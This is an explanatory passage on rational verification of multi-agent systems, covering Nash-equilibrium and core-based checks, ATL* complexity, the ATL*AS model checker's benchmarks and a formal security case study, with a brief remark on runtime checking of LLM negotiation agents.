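Requiring a system to succeed against every possible environment can rule out all useful behaviour. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a car that has to protect its passenger. If all the other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the best strategy is to leave the car locked in a garage. Rational verification assumes instead that the other drivers have their own goals and pursue them sensibly.

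Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, describe the usual setting, in which each agent has an LTL goal. For a property φ, a verifier can check two things:

- E-Nash: φ is true on the path of at least one Nash equilibrium.
- A-Nash: φ is true on the paths of all Nash equilibria.

The E-Nash and A-Nash tests correspond to "some path" and "all paths" in ordinary model checking, restricted to the paths that rational agents could produce. In the rocket example, F caP passes the E-Nash test but fails the A-Nash test, while F fuelOK passes both.

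A strategy with memory covers infinitely many histories, so a program needs a finite way to represent it. Gutierrez and colleagues use finite-state machines that read the current state and output an action. For LTL goals, these machines are as good as any other strategy.

Rational verification is computationally hard even with two agents. Suppose agent 1's goal is φ and agent 2's goal is ¬φ. If φ is true in some equilibrium, agent 2 loses and cannot win by changing its strategy, so agent 1's strategy guarantees φ. Conversely, any strategy of agent 1 that guarantees φ forms an equilibrium with every strategy of agent 2. The E-Nash test therefore gives the same answer as the ATL* formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩φ. Checking such formulas is 2EXPTIME-hard for agents with memory, so rational verification is at least as hard.

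In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose agent 3 also wants the cargo in Paris, and everyone idles in state 1. This is an equilibrium, because neither agent 1 nor agent 3 can deliver the cargo without the other. But if the two can make a binding agreement, they have no reason to keep idling.

Gutierrez and colleagues therefore study the core, which consists of the strategy profiles from which no group of agents could benefit by deviating together. In the basic version, a deviation counts only if the group benefits whatever the remaining agents do. The profile in which everyone idles is not in the core, because ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true. The same argument excludes every other profile in which the cargo never arrives, so F caP is true throughout the core, although it is false in some Nash equilibria. Ability claims such as ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP thus help to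 determine what rational agents will do, and Gutierrez and colleagues show that ATL* can characterise the core in general.

In a second version of the core, the remaining agents' responses count only if they are credible, meaning that they leave those agents no worse off than before. The complexity of the problems ranges from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME (triply exponential time), depending on the version and the question.

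### Tools and a case study

ATL\*AS, the model checker of Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, is the first tool built specifically for ATL*. It handles agents with full information and memory, on finite or infinite paths. One version lists every state explicitly, and the other is symbolic, representing sets of states as compact Boolean functions.

One test on finite paths checked whether a coalition can bring a counter to its maximum value. The explicit version took more than 27 hours on a model with almost 500,000 states, while the symbolic version took less than an hour and a half on one with over three million.

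Long formulas remain a problem for both versions. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested goals that combined more and more conditions in a model with only about 1,000 states. The run time grew exponentially from 12 conditions on, and all three programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources at 19 or more.

Checking is often several orders of magnitude slower on infinite paths. The researchers compared ATL\*AS on these paths with MCMAS-SL[1G], an existing tool for a richer logic. In the model, several processes compete for a shared resource, and the property is that each process has a strategy that ensures it never waits forever.

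| Processes | States | MCMAS-SL[1G] | ATL\*AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 16.9 hours | 21.4 seconds |

The paper claims a speed-up of up to four orders of magnitude, but the largest factor in these figures, for six processes, is about 2,800. The figures also show that the number of states alone is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

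In the computer security case study, one attacker moves between five servers, and two defenders with a shared budget can monitor, clean or restore them. The symbolic version took less than an hour to check whether the attacker can enforce F G compromised_1 in models with over a million states, where compromised_1 means that the attacker has compromised server 1. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli then looked for the smallest budget that lets the defenders guarantee F G ¬compromised_1 in a ten-step attack on confidential data. The defenders needed a budget of 10, 12 or 14, depending on the rule they use to judge how suspicious a server is.

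These budgets guarantee only that server 1 is secure in the last state, because that is what F G ¬compromised_1 means on a finite path. The attacker could copy the server's data in step five, and the formula would still be true if the defenders cleaned the server by the end. To protect the data, the defenders need G ¬compromised_1, which requires server 1 to be secure in every state. Neither formula covers the other four servers.

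The treatment of partial information has a similar effect. Real defenders don't know where the attacker is. In the model, the defenders' observations limit which actions they may take, but their strategies can still depend on the full state. For example, they can choose to monitor the server the attacker has just entered. Defenders who had to rely on their own observations would need at least the reported budgets, and possibly more.

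Other recent tools include VITAMIN, a framework from March 2025 (cited in *A Timed Obstruction Logic for Dynamic Game Models*), and Nat-STV, from 2025 (cited in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions*, 2025). Nat-STV is for "natural" strategies, which are simple enough for people to follow.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports no earlier work that uses this kind of verification to check whether agents built on large language models follow a negotiation protocol. The paper does not attempt it either, because full model checking would be impractical at the scale and speed of a live system. Its software instead checks the agents' messages against specific conditions during the negotiation.

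Such a check covers only the part of a single run that has already happened. It can detect a violation of a condition that must always be true, such as G roL, but never a violation of F caP, because the cargo might still arrive later. It also cannot determine what an agent is able to do, since that also depends on courses of events that did not occur.
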